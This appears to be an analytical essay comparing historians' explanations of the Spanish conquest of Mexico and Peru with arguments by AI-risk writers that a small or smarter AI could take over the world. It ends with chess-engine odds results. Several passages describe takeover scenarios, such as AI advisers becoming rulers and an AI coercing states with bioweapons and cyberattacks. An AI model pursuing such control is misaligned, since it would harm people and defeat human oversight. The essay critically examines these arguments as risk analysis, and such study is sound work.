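# What the Debate over Spanish Superiority in the Conquest of the Americas Implies for Arguments about Smarter AI

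## The theories of Spanish superiority and the case against them

The Spanish conquest of the Americas was a series of invasions, beginning in the Caribbean after 1492, in which Spaniards and their indigenous allies overthrew many of the states of Mexico, Central America and the Andes. Its two most famous episodes are the fall of the Aztec empire to an expedition under Hernando Cortés (1519–1521) and the collapse of the Inca empire after Francisco Pizarro seized its ruler in 1532. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence cite these episodes as a precedent, arguing that if a few hundred Europeans could bring down empires, a machine smarter than people might do the same to humanity. Whether the precedent holds depends on why the Spaniards won, and historians' explanations of that have changed.

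### The two invasions

The governor of Cuba chose Cortés to lead a voyage and then withdrew permission, but Cortés sailed anyway and landed on the Mexican coast on 21 April 1519, according to The New York Review of Books. He had about five hundred men. Tenochtitlan, an island city on the site of today's Mexico City, lay inland. Its people, the Mexica, led the alliance that historians usually call the Aztec empire. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) puts the city's population at a quarter of a million.

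The Spaniards entered Tenochtitlan on 8 November 1519, where the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma, received them. They stayed for more than five months. Then a larger Spanish force landed on the coast to arrest Cortés, who went to meet it and persuaded most of its men to join him. The men he had left in the city massacred dancers at a religious festival, its people rose up, and the Spaniards fled along the causeways. By Townsend's figures, they lost four to six hundred men and at least a thousand of their allies from Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Mexica. Cortés regrouped, received new shiploads of men and horses, and in April 1521 counted about nine hundred Spaniards. A much larger force of allies from indigenous states and peoples, who fought for their own ends, went with them. Tenochtitlan fell later that year.

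Pizarro's force was smaller still. He met the Inca emperor Atahualpa at the highland town of Cajamarca on 16 November 1532 with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Diamond (1997), in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*, puts the emperor's army at about 80,000, citing a Spanish eyewitness. Atahualpa had just won a civil war and came into the town square with thousands of unarmed followers. The Spaniards, hidden around the square, charged, seized him, and by their own count killed six or seven thousand people without losing a man. Atahualpa paid a ransom of gold that filled a room 22 feet by 17 to a height of more than 8 feet, but after eight months Pizarro had him executed. Inca armies fought on, and in 1536 they besieged the Spaniards in both Cuzco and Lima.

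Nearly all these numbers come from the winning side, which had reasons to make its own force look small and the enemy's look vast.

### Three theories

From here on, "superiority theory" means a theory that explains the conquest by some greater mental, communicative or cultural ability of the Spaniards. The nineteenth-century version goes back to William Hickling Prescott, an American historian who published narratives of the conquest of Mexico in 1843 and of Peru in 1847. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review essay on eight recent books, describes the plot that later writers took from him. Strong, intelligent, resourceful and technologically advanced European men drive the action, and indigenous people appear either as barbarous enemies who never had a chance or as victims of Spanish cruelty. Dyck also counts racial superiority among the tradition's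 hallmarks, and although historians have dropped that doctrine, the plot has outlasted it.

Tzvetan Todorov, a Bulgarian-born literary theorist who worked in Paris, explained the conquest by differences in communication, where Prescott's followers had explained it by race. He denied that the Indians were naturally inferior, and pointed out that it was they who quickly learned the invaders' language. He thought the Spaniards treated communication as something that passes between people, and so asked what to do, while the Mexica treated it as something that passes between people and the world, through omens and the calendar, and so asked how to know. On this account, a Mexica ruler faced with an unheard-of arrival looks for its meaning, finds no precedent and freezes, while Cortés finds out which local groups are enemies. Townsend quotes Todorov as saying that the Indians were "inadequate in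 a situation requiring improvisation" and held a "paralyzing belief that the Spaniards are gods".

In the book's opening chapter, reissued in Spanish in *La conquista de América* (2024), Todorov says that his main interest is more a moralist's than a historian's and that the present matters to him more than the past. Two decades after the first edition of 1982, Kellogg (2003), in *Encountering People, Creating Texts*, still admired the book's account of how Spaniards came to know the people they had conquered, but found its descriptions of those people more ethnocentric than they had once seemed.

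Jared Diamond asks why Atahualpa walked into so obvious a trap, and his answer is that the Spaniards had the benefit of written knowledge, which required no special talent on their part. The emperor's information came by word of mouth, mainly from an envoy who had spent two days with the Spaniards on the march, saw them at their most disorganized and reported that he could tie them all up with 200 men. Spaniards had been conquering Panama since 1510, some 600 miles from the Inca frontier, yet no word of them seems to have reached the Incas before Pizarro's first landing in 1527. Pizarro could not read, but he came from a society in which reports, books and pamphlets circulated, and he modelled the ambush on what Cortés had done to Moctezuma. Diamond concludes that literacy had given the Spaniards a large stock of knowledge about how people behave, while Atahualpa had never heard of a comparable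 threat to anyone. Diamond attributes the slaughter that followed the trap to steel and horses.

These three theories differ on what advantage the Spaniards had. Raw intelligence is the ability to find good actions in new situations, holding information, tools and resources fixed. Accumulated experience is knowledge gained from earlier cases, one's own or others', and passed on. In Todorov's account, Cortés has something close to greater raw intelligence, though Todorov traces it to culture. In Diamond's account, Pizarro has more accumulated experience, and the argument would hold even if he were less intelligent than Atahualpa.

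The idea of holding tools and information fixed is old in this debate. In the sixteenth century, Michel de Montaigne argued that the Spaniards would have had no chance of winning without their tricks, metal and firearms, and without the other side's shock at seeing bearded strangers and horses for the first time. Todorov, in *The Morality of Conquest*, thought this illegitimate, because metalworking and guns are bound up with the rest of a society and can't be removed while leaving everything else unchanged. He also asked why, if strangeness paralyses, the sight of beardless men with another religion did not paralyse the Spaniards. He preferred the approach of Montesquieu, who held in the eighteenth century that superstition had left both empires unable to defend themselves, and that Cortés would have failed if a Descartes had taught in Mexico a hundred years earlier.

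The point about metalworking is fair as a comparison of societies, but it doesn't help compare minds, because a man swinging a steel sword at Cajamarca did not need to know how to smelt iron. By 1519 Spaniards had a generation of experience with Caribbean peoples, while nobody in Tenochtitlan had ever seen a horse. This difference in experience explains why one side's methods were new to the other but not the reverse. Such asymmetric novelty can exist between two equally intelligent parties.

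### The white gods

Todorov's theory depends on Moctezuma having been paralysed, and the main evidence for this is the story that the Mexica took the Spaniards for gods. Townsend disputes that story, starting with its date. Francisco López de Gómara was one of the first to publish it, in 1552, more than thirty years after the landing. He had been Cortés's chaplain and secretary and had never crossed the Atlantic. Restall (2016), in *Moses, Caesar, Hero, Anti-hero*, notes that Cortés's letters to the king were a crucial source for Gómara. Yet in those letters, written during the war, Cortés never claimed that anyone had taken him for a god.

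The fuller legend appeared later still. It says that the god Quetzalcoatl vanished into the east and promised to return in a certain year, which was the year Cortés arrived. Townsend relies here on Susan Gillespie, who went through every sixteenth-century text in which Quetzalcoatl appears. Pieces of the tale turn up separately in the decades after the conquest, at first attached to a mortal hero with a different name. They come together only in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, a compilation on Mexica life that the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún produced with indigenous assistants. Even that version has problems. In it the Mexica also take an earlier explorer, Juan de Grijalva, for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, which undercuts the match between the promised year and Cortés's arrival. And Cholula, the one city in the empire where Quetzalcoatl was prominent, was by Townsend's account the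 only one to mount a concerted attack on Cortés during his march inland.

The story that the Spaniards were taken for gods has some basis. Speakers of Nahuatl, the language of the Mexica and many of their neighbours, apparently called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". Townsend argues that the word covered much more, including capricious powers and people who impersonated a deity in a ceremony. She cites a joke told by the conquistador Bernal Díaz del Castillo. Cortés once sent a scarred, lame, one-eyed old musketeer named Heredia into the forest, firing shots in the air, so that the locals could show him off as a *teotl* come to kill their enemies. The trick makes much more sense if the word meant a dangerous sorcerer than if it meant a glorious divinity. The locals also needed a name for the newcomers, and they could not use the usual one, a person's town or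 office, for strangers from no place they knew.

### Who wrote the sources, and why

Cortés was legally a rebel, and he needed a success that King Charles V could accept. The king could annex only territory that submitted willingly or that Spain had won in a just war. So in his letters Cortés says that Moctezuma handed over his empire soon after the Spaniards arrived, and he treats everyone who resisted afterwards as a traitor. Cortés also claimed that he arrested Moctezuma within a week. Francis Brooks doubts this, and Townsend adopts his argument. For five months Cortés sent nobody the news of his triumph, though he had men who could build ships, and he describes Moctezuma as a prisoner in one passage and as a ruler in the next. Townsend dates the arrest to about April 1520, when the rival Spanish force appeared and Cortés had nothing left to lose.

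Indigenous writers had their own motives. Sahagún's assistants were sons and grandsons of the priests and nobles of Tenochtitlan, whom others could blame for failing to foresee the conquest. It was easier for the assistants to believe that their forebears had read the omens correctly and been paralysed by the truth. The old men they spoke to in the 1550s also didn't know what had happened in the palace. They had been young warriors at the time, and Moctezuma's closest advisers had died in the war. James Lockhart, the historian who did most to bring Nahuatl documents into the field, noticed that the codex's account of the conquest reads like a fable, with comets, until the festival massacre, and like a military record after it. The change comes at about the point where the informants' own memories would begin.

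The case that the story was invented is strong because the motives fit the dates. The claim is missing from the one document that a participant certainly wrote at the time, and it grows as the witnesses die. A motive alone would not prove that anyone invented the story.

### What Moctezuma did

Townsend then looks at what Moctezuma did, as opposed to what people later said about him. After the first sighting of a Spanish ship in 1517, he had the coast watched. When Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, boats and horses, which his people called "deer". Messengers came and went continuously during the Spaniards' march inland. Díaz recalled that by the time they reached the city, Moctezuma had heard so much about their standard sermon that he asked them not to give it again.

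Townsend gives a political explanation for Moctezuma's decision to let the Spaniards in anyway, which historians long attributed to awe or cowardice. He had offered them annual tribute to turn back, and had apparently tried at least twice to have them killed while they were still far off. By then he knew that they won battles in open country. The neighbouring cities tolerated Mexica arrogance in exchange for peace and closeness to power, and heavy losses in a battle fought in their view, just outside the capital, could have ended his rule even if he won. Gómara, though he talks of gods, also says Moctezuma's "truest reason" was fear of an uprising among the Otomí, the Tlaxcalans and others. Townsend infers these motives from actions, partly with the help of late authors she distrusts elsewhere, so her reconstruction is only plausible. But unlike the view that Moctezuma was paralysed, it explains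 the watchers, the painters and the tribute offers.

Part of the old picture survives. According to the friar Diego Durán's informant, Moctezuma summoned priests and sages from across his realm to search their books and traditions for any account of the strangers, and they found almost nothing. His questions were sensible, but the records did not contain the answer. This weakens Todorov's argument much more than Diamond's, which was about archives. Diamond has a different problem, because the same chapter explains Moctezuma's conduct by repeating as fact that he took Cortés for a returning god. Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, raises the more general doubt that Europeans may have exaggerated the role of writing because they overrate literacy.

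### Better equipped or better people

Townsend suspects that the story of the white gods has lasted because it explains how so few Spaniards defeated the Mexica. Many people fear that without this religious misunderstanding, they would have to conclude that the Mexica were in some way lesser. Trying to rule out that conclusion, the historian Felipe Fernández-Armesto rejected any suggestion that the Spaniards were "better, or better-equipped, technically, morally or intellectually". Townsend replies that these are separate claims, and that one group can be better equipped technically without being better morally or intellectually, because a people's technology does not necessarily depend on their intelligence.

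To show how that could be, she borrows the other half of Diamond's book. Settled farming leads over time to larger populations and more inventions, and it starts early where the local wild plants are worth farming. The Fertile Crescent had wheat and peas, while Mesoamerica had teosinte, a wild grass with tiny bunches of seeds that took millennia of part-time cultivation to become something like modern maize. On this account Mexico started later, which is enough to explain why the Mexica had obsidian and the Spanish had steel, without any difference in intelligence. The argument shows that a technological gap need not reflect a gap in intelligence, but it cannot show that the two sides were equally intelligent, which neither Townsend nor anyone else in this debate has measured. She can point to Mexica poetry, goldwork, books and calendars, and to how quickly the Mexica understood what they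 were facing.

### Restall's five factors

Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) is the best-known attack on the superiority theories. Its last chapter deals with them directly and offers five factors in their place, which SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a study guide, sets out:

1. Epidemic disease, which weakened both empires from within.
2. Disunity. People were loyal to a town or city-state, and subjects of the Mexica felt no duty to save the empire.
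3. Spanish weapons, by which Restall means above all the steel sword.
4. The circumstances of the fighting. Indigenous warriors had homes, families and fields to protect, while the invaders had only their lives to lose. Restall also cites the Mexica custom of fighting to take captives, although Townsend, following Inga Clendinnen, denies that they fought the Spaniards that way.
5. The wider age of expansion, a worldwide process to which the Mexica, the Incas and the Songhay of West Africa also belonged.

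Restall attributes the conquest mostly to disease, disunity and steel, and does not list superior intelligence as a cause. In a passage reprinted in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he writes that the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. Such factors are complementary because each increases the effect of the others, so removing one can make the whole effort fail.

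The updated 2021 edition leaves the text unchanged and adds an afterword. Dyck reports that Restall admits in the afterword that he trusted some sources too readily, including Díaz and Sahagún. Restall also now finds the phrase "native allies" too centred on the Spaniards, since local leaders were often the ones who forged the alliances.

### What historians still dispute

Townsend and Restall both think technology mattered, and they disagree mainly about the alliances. Townsend wants technology "front and center", and she includes ships, navigation and printing presses as well as weapons. Restall thinks the value of the steel sword is beyond doubt, but he calls the view that weaponry explains everything a modern form of the old superiority myth. Townsend argues that technology allowed the Spaniards to keep their allies, because local rulers saw what the newcomers could do to a village and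 how many more ships might come. If so, disunity is not a separate cause on a par with steel, as Restall lists it. Diamond agrees with Townsend that many peoples joined only after the Spaniards had won battles unassisted.

Restall also has critics on the other side. In *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), the art historian Samuel Edgerton complained that some of the seven myths were straw men that few present-day readers would admit to believing. He also thought Restall underrated the mounted lancer and the audacity of the conquistadors. The point about audacity is the closest this later debate comes to a defence of Spanish superiority, and it concerns nerve and upbringing more than intellect.

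The larger change since 2003 is in the questions historians ask. Dyck traces it to the New Conquest History, a body of scholarship since the 1990s that uses indigenous-language and archival sources and stresses indigenous actors. It grew out of Lockhart's work on Nahuatl texts. From this perspective, "how did a small group of Spaniards defeat the armies of massive Indigenous empires?" is a misleading question, which scholars inherited from the conquistadors' own boasting. A better question is how people of many origins, most of them indigenous, became allies and what each wanted from the alliance. R. Alan Covey, one of the historians under review, calls the continuing stress on Spanish social and technological advantages "an uncomfortable legacy". The eight books differ, though. Fernando Cervantes still argues that the conquistadors transformed Europe's conception of the world more or less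 through their own agency, a judgement that Dyck finds hard to accept.

The objection to asking how so few Spaniards won is a good one for Mexico, where the army that took Tenochtitlan was overwhelmingly indigenous. It applies less well to Cajamarca, where, according to eyewitnesses, the 168 Spaniards had only some indigenous guides with them and did the killing in the square themselves.

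## The argument from the conquistadors to AI takeover

Writers on AI risk use "AI takeover" to mean AI systems gaining control that humans can no longer reverse. Daniel Kokotajlo tried to draw a lesson about takeover from the conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an influential blog post for AI Impacts, a group that studies how advanced AI may develop. Others were still linking to the post in March 2026. Kokotajlo had read only Wikipedia on the subject when he wrote it, and he warned readers that he was not a historian and that the cases were suggestive about AI but proved nothing.

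### The rule he wanted to break

Kokotajlo was arguing against the claim that taking over the world requires more power than the rest of the world combined. On this view, anyone who wants to do it must either start out as something like China or the United States or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. This is his summary of a view he had heard from the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others.

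Applied to AI, the rule is reassuring. A new system will probably appear in a laboratory, with little money and no army. Kokotajlo explained in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, that on this view it would need god-like intelligence or technology to outweigh everyone else. In a later review of his own post, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, on the forum LessWrong, he calls one form of this view "The China Argument": China is far more capable than any single person and can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than any person to do it. To show how much this argument matters, he cites a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith put the chance of takeover at only 40% even if a misaligned AI had escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage.

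### The argument in steps

Besides Cortés and Pizarro, Kokotajlo cites Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander. In 1506 Afonso helped plan the seizure of the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean, and by Kokotajlo's account he had carried out the plan by 1513. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon and gunpowder than he did. Kokotajlo hadn't heard of Afonso until the morning he wrote the post. He guessed from the first two cases that there would be a third like them and went looking for it.

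The argument comes to this:

1. In the early sixteenth century, three small European forces each took control of a huge region, or in Afonso's case of its main ports, within a few years.
2. Each began with a minuscule share of the region's resources and power, had a great deal to learn about the place, and was fighting its own side at the same time.
3. Each had better technology and more strategic and diplomatic cunning than its opponents, but not that much more.
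4. So a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world without having more power than everyone it faces.
5. An AI could have an edge over people of about the same size.
6. So it is less implausible than people tend to think that a small AI could take over the world in mildly favourable circumstances.

Kokotajlo thinks better software might be enough for the technological half of step 5, without swarms of self-replicating nanobots. It could, for instance, pilot drones, aim anti-missile defences, break into networks, analyse intelligence and write propaganda. He imagines a conflict between human factions rather than between humans and robots. A faction with AI advisers might defeat one without them and find at the end that the advisers had become the rulers.

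A reader immediately objected to step 3, pointing out that obsidian shattered against Spanish steel and calling the technological gap vast. Kokotajlo conceded that it was, judging by the results. He had meant that someone comparing the two armies on paper would have seen masses of foot soldiers with shields and bows on both sides, and would have badly underrated the difference the rest of the equipment made. He expects people to underrate an army with AI-designed drones and rockets in the same way.

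If "power" means whatever decides the outcome, the winner always had more of it and no case could break the rule. The rule is useful to a forecaster only if power can be counted beforehand, as soldiers, money and weapons can. By that count, the five hundred men who landed in Mexico are an exception. Step 2 makes their success look a little more impressive than it was, because it counts the men who landed and leaves out most of their backing. Kokotajlo acknowledges that reinforcements came, and that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed their claim to represent a great king just to get an audience.

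### Experience, talent and a parenthesis

Kokotajlo considers several explanations for the European successes. He denies cherry-picking the successes, although he admitted to a half-serious worry about luck. He accepts technology as part of the answer, but doubts that five hundred local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the missing factor is cunning. In his account, the conquistadors knew when they could get away with breaking their word, which outrages people would tolerate and how to talk their way out of military disaster, while the locals often misjudged them.

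Kokotajlo's account is not a superiority theory, because he attributes the conquerors' cunning to accumulated experience, as Diamond does, though without Diamond's emphasis on writing. He says they can't all have been exceptional commanders, because that would put "too much innate talent" in one small region at one time. Instead, they had experience of conquest that their opponents lacked. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa. But when he discusses how little Cortés knew on arrival, he says the conquistadors were apparently good at learning and improvising, and that a superhuman AI would be too. That explanation is closer to raw intelligence, and he gives no evidence that they learned faster than the Mexica did.

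Step 5 now has a gap, since presumably no AI would have experience of taking over the world. The argument that a smarter AI could do so therefore depends on a suggestion Kokotajlo makes in a parenthesis: "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage."

The three conquests can't show whether greater intelligence can substitute for experience. By Kokotajlo's account, the two sides differed in experience and not noticeably in talent, so the cases can show at most what a difference in experience can do. Intelligence can sometimes replace experience, as when a good enough engineer calculates that a bridge will fail, where another would need to have seen one fall. But some of what the Spaniards learned from experience was simply how people behave, for example that an empire may go on obeying its ruler after strangers have taken him hostage. A clever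 newcomer might guess that, but Pizarro could rely on the example of Mexico.

In discussion with readers, Kokotajlo relied more on the point he had made in parentheses. He was fairly convinced that an AI could take over the world if it surpassed our best minds by as much as they surpass average people, because the gap between the conquistadors and their victims was surely smaller than that. This argument works only if both gaps are of the same kind, but on his own explanation the Spaniards were ahead in experience and equipment, while the imagined AI is ahead in intelligence.

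### A "cognitively superior system"

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a January 2026 essay that its author wrote with extensive help from AI, collects historical precedents for thirteen risks from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Pizarro is in the first group of precedents, which illustrates the claim that when a much smarter and better organised agent enters a domain, it typically rebuilds that domain to suit itself. The author concludes from Peru that a "small, cognitively superior system" can prevail without controlling much, as long as it captures a few critical levers of power.

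The essay's description of Pizarro doesn't support the word "cognitively". It credits him with superior coordination and ruthlessness, and mentions an ongoing civil war and a population already weakened by disease. The paragraph on Cortés similarly lists his timing, alliances, use of terror, and modest advantages in information and coordination, then predicts that a superintelligence would have "a far larger gap in modeling power and strategic foresight". Calling the AI's gap larger implies that Cortés had a smaller gap of the same kind, which most historians no longer believe.

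The same group of precedents includes rabbits in Australia and brown tree snakes in Guam, which came to dominate whole ecosystems after small introductions. The author attributes this to a local advantage and fast breeding. These cases are decent evidence that a small beginning can lead to dominance, but they also show that this can happen without any cognitive advantage.

On a more charitable reading, "cognitively superior" describes only the AI, and the essay uses Pizarro to illustrate how much a small force can do by capturing the right person. The claim that a better mind would win then rests mainly on the dominance of humans over other animals, and the conquest of Peru does not support it.

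### Shulman, and Yudkowsky and Soares

Carl Shulman, a longtime researcher on AI risk, uses the conquest more carefully. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, a 2023 podcast interview with Patel, he credits the comparison to an OpenAI employee, evidently Kokotajlo, who had moved there. Shulman says the Spaniards had some major technological advantages that let them win local battles, but were so outnumbered that they would have perished on their own. Their victories made them a Schelling point (an option people converge on without agreeing in advance) for groups that already resented Aztec rule. Most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztecs were local, and the Spaniards gradually subjugated them too.

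Spanish intelligence plays no part in this account. The AI in Shulman's scenario can win allies by threatening countries with bioweapons and cyberattacks, and by offering advanced technology to those that cooperate. Shulman then adds that it would do this with superhuman skill. He supports that claim separately, by looking at what the most successful human negotiators and politicians have achieved and asking what someone far better could do. He takes from the conquest only the idea that human factions, each looking after itself, might do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

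Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten armies with far better technology. Shulman answered that the better-equipped armies could destroy any fixed position and failed only to suppress insurgents while observing legal and ethical limits. He argued that an AI with access to billions of phone cameras would not have to respect those limits. His answer depends on what an AI could do, which the history of the sixteenth century doesn't help to settle.

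Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make what can be called the intelligence-advantage argument, that an AI could defeat or disempower humanity mainly because it is smarter. Their case, as presented in AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), doesn't depend on why Atahualpa fell. It rests on two other comparisons. The first is that intelligence made humans the dominant species, so a greater intelligence would displace them. The second is that anyone can be sure the chess engine Stockfish will beat a human without knowing which moves it will play. They also suggest that an AI on the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, but that claim relies on its speed, its ability to copy itself and its never needing rest, which go beyond raw intelligence.

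### Two uses of one case

Kokotajlo mainly uses the conquest as a counterexample to the rule that no one can take power without having more soldiers and wealth than their opponents. A single exception is enough to refute that rule, and Pizarro's victory over the Incas is one, whether he won through steel, germs or nerve. In his June 2020 talk, Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' success to their technology and hardly mentions cunning.

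The conquest can also be used as evidence that the more intelligent side wins, as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* seems to use it. This argument works only if the Spaniards were more intelligent than their opponents and won because of it. Because the superiority theories fail, we have no grounds for believing either. A smarter AI could still win, and intelligence could still be useful in a war, but anyone who thinks a smarter AI would win has to argue for it from something other than Mexico and Peru.

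The counterexample still holds, but it shows only that such a takeover is possible, not how often one happens. The rule also allowed for a newcomer that grows faster than everyone else, and Cortés's force did grow. By Kokotajlo's figures, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 indigenous warriors took part in the final assault on Tenochtitlan. People who held the rule were thinking of an AI that grows by rapidly improving itself. They had overlooked the route Cortés took, which was to persuade existing powers to join him, and Kokotajlo thinks takeovers generally work this way. But if those indigenous powers were using Cortés as much as he was using them, "a small force conquered Mexico" is a poor description of what happened in 1521.

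The argument also extrapolates from conquering a region to taking over the world. In the discussion of the talk, one reader asked why no empire has covered the globe if each conquest makes the next one easier. Another replied that communication and cohesion get harder as an empire grows. Those limits might constrain an AI less than they constrained Spain, but the conquistadors' success is not evidence that they would.

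### If the Spaniards had no edge in cunning

Kokotajlo writes that if he is wrong and the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning or experience, "then the conclusion is even stronger". Presumably he means that they would then have won with fewer advantages, so an AI would need fewer too.

If the Spanish won without superior cunning, other factors must have brought the empires down. Restall proposes disease, disunity and steel. An AI wouldn't automatically have a counterpart to any of these, so a Spanish victory without superior cunning doesn't by itself make AI takeover more likely. Shulman's scenario supplies some counterparts, but he has to argue for each.

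After Matthew Barnett and others pressed him on epidemics, Kokotajlo qualified his argument with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", but later withdrew the qualification. Afonso is his best evidence that it is unnecessary, since neither plague nor civil war helped Afonso. But Afonso took ports and did not overthrow the empires behind them. He also often found local allies, and Kokotajlo thinks Afonso's ships, armour and cannon were better in some respects.

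The fallback also has a drawback. If the Spaniards had no advantage in experience, the conquest might be a stronger counterexample, but it would lose its link to smarter AI, because there would be no such advantage for an AI's intelligence to substitute for.

### Predictions made in advance

In May 2020 Kokotajlo set out to read a proper history, and first wrote down what he expected to find. He then graded himself.

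| Prediction | Confidence | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Disease killed at least a tenth as many of Cortés's allies as of his enemies, and at most ten times as many | 80% | Yes |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without disease | 80% | Yes |
| There is evidence that disease helped the Spaniards to keep control later | 60% | Probably not |
| Cortés knew much more than Mexica leaders about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans | 90% | Probably, but by less than expected |
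| The Mexica understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the reverse | 80% | Yes |
| The Mexica were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| In Peru, disease mattered mainly by reducing troop numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés | 90% | Yes |
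| The Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs | 50% | Yes |
| The Incas knew of it vaguely at most | 90% | Yes |

He also predicted, without giving a probability, that Inca rulers would make at least three serious mistakes that knowledge of Cortés would have prevented. He found three: they let Pizarro through their defences, walked unarmed into his ambush, and obeyed the captive emperor while the Spaniards stalled for time.

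The predictions about what each side knew did well, but the one about cunning did not. Kokotajlo thought the Mexica had made mistakes, but found it hard to say how unreasonable their decisions were, and he was surprised by how good their intelligence-gathering had been from the moment Cortés arrived. This fits his explanation based on experience and doesn't support the idea that the Spaniards had better judgement.

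Kokotajlo used a 1,400-page volume that combines Prescott's *History of the Conquest of Peru* with his earlier history of Mexico. Prescott is also the historian to whom Dyck traces the plot in which clever Europeans drive the action. The choice of book clearly affects one of Kokotajlo's verdicts. He thinks Cortés could have won without disease, mainly because Cortés ruled all of Mexico for several months before disease arrived. If Townsend is right that Cortés invented that early rule, this verdict loses much of its support. The verdict on cunning is more robust, because Kokotajlo was undecided even after reading a historian inclined to admire the conquistadors.

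A reader told Kokotajlo that a book as old as Prescott's was a poor guide and recommended Restall. Kokotajlo thought Restall worth reading, but replied that the modern books were arguably more tendentious, since Prescott was at least trying to recount events. In a later note on the original post, he writes that after reading "three giant history books" he considers his first claims correct. In his review under *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, he says that the post held up very well and that the criticism about disease seems to have been pretty wrong. He doesn't name the books in either place, so it is hard to tell how independent they were of Prescott. Better histories could still confirm only the first four steps of his argument, because sixteenth-century history can't settle whether intelligence can stand in for experience.

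## Raw intelligence

If the superiority theories are wrong, nobody can work out from the conquests of Mexico and Peru how much raw intelligence matters, because the two sides had about the same amount of it. They differed in weapons, experience, allies and diseases. Similarly, if an agronomist gives every plot in a field the same amount of water and varies only the fertiliser, the harvest will show the effect of the fertiliser but not of the water. The water doesn't explain why some plots did better, but that doesn't mean crops can do without it.

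A little algebra makes the point exact. Let Δ stand for the Spaniards' lead over their opponents in something, and suppose, crudely, that their margin of victory M is a sum:

$$M = a\,\Delta I + b\,\Delta E + c\,\Delta T + \dots$$

Here I is intelligence, E is experience, T is technology, and a, b and c are how much a unit of each contributes. If the two sides were equally intelligent, ΔI is zero, so the first term is zero whatever the value of a. The Spaniards would then have won by the same margin no matter how much intelligence contributes to winning.

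Nobody tested the intelligence of either side, so their equality is an assumption. But we would learn little about the effect of intelligence from a small difference in either direction, because the Spaniards also had steel, horses and a generation of Caribbean experience, and two or three conquests are too few to separate the effects. Cortés and Moctezuma surely differed in ability as individuals, but inferring that difference from who won assumes that ability decided the outcome.

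Because the Spaniards were no more intelligent than the people they conquered, the inference in *Precedents for the Unprecedented* from Pizarro to a "cognitively superior system" doesn't hold. Nor can a sceptic infer from the Spanish victory that intelligence doesn't decide such contests and that a very intelligent AI is no special danger. The victory shows only that a small force can bring down a large state without greater raw intelligence, not whether greater intelligence would be enough. Moctezuma's watchers on the coast and Pizarro's ambush both took planning, so intelligence played a part even though the two sides were equal in it.

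### Chess at odds

Chess players do differ in ability, and people have measured the differences closely. Chess also has an old custom of giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. This lets us ask how much material a given lead in skill can replace.

Chess players have Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo designed so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is:

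$$S_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The formula predicts a score of 0.5 when ratings are equal and about 0.76 for a lead of 200 points. It can also be used in reverse to find the rating that would have predicted a given score.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) provides a good example. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine built around a neural network, and its developers run special versions for odds games. On 29 November 2025, players at a Jerusalem club met it in slow games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move and prize money for wins and draws. In 31 of the games Leela started without a rook. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5, which is 22 points out of 31, or 0.71 per game. The players in those games had an average rating of 2166. Running the formula backwards:

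$$R = 2166 + 400 \log_{10}\frac{0.71}{0.29} \approx 2321$$

So without a rook, the engine performed like a FIDE Master, a title that requires a rating of 2300. It played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to a dozen games running at once. Its true level may be higher, because most of its opponents were between 12 and 23, and young players often improve faster than their ratings.

The engine has also faced stronger opponents. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, completed three matches against it in 2025. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the odds bots, described them on a chess forum in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025). The most recent results are in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), which describes a prize contest in which the engine gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. In a match of slow games at knight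 odds, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading after seven games, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

| Date | Handicap for the engine | Time for each human player | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A knight | Slow | Benjamin | Benjamin ahead 4–3 with one game left |
| May 2025 | A knight | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Leela won 14–2 |
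| By July 2025 | A queen | Bullet (a minute or so) | Nakamura | Drawn match |
| About 1 July 2025 | A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Nakamura | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Club players and masters rated 1900 to 2463 | Leela won 22–9 |
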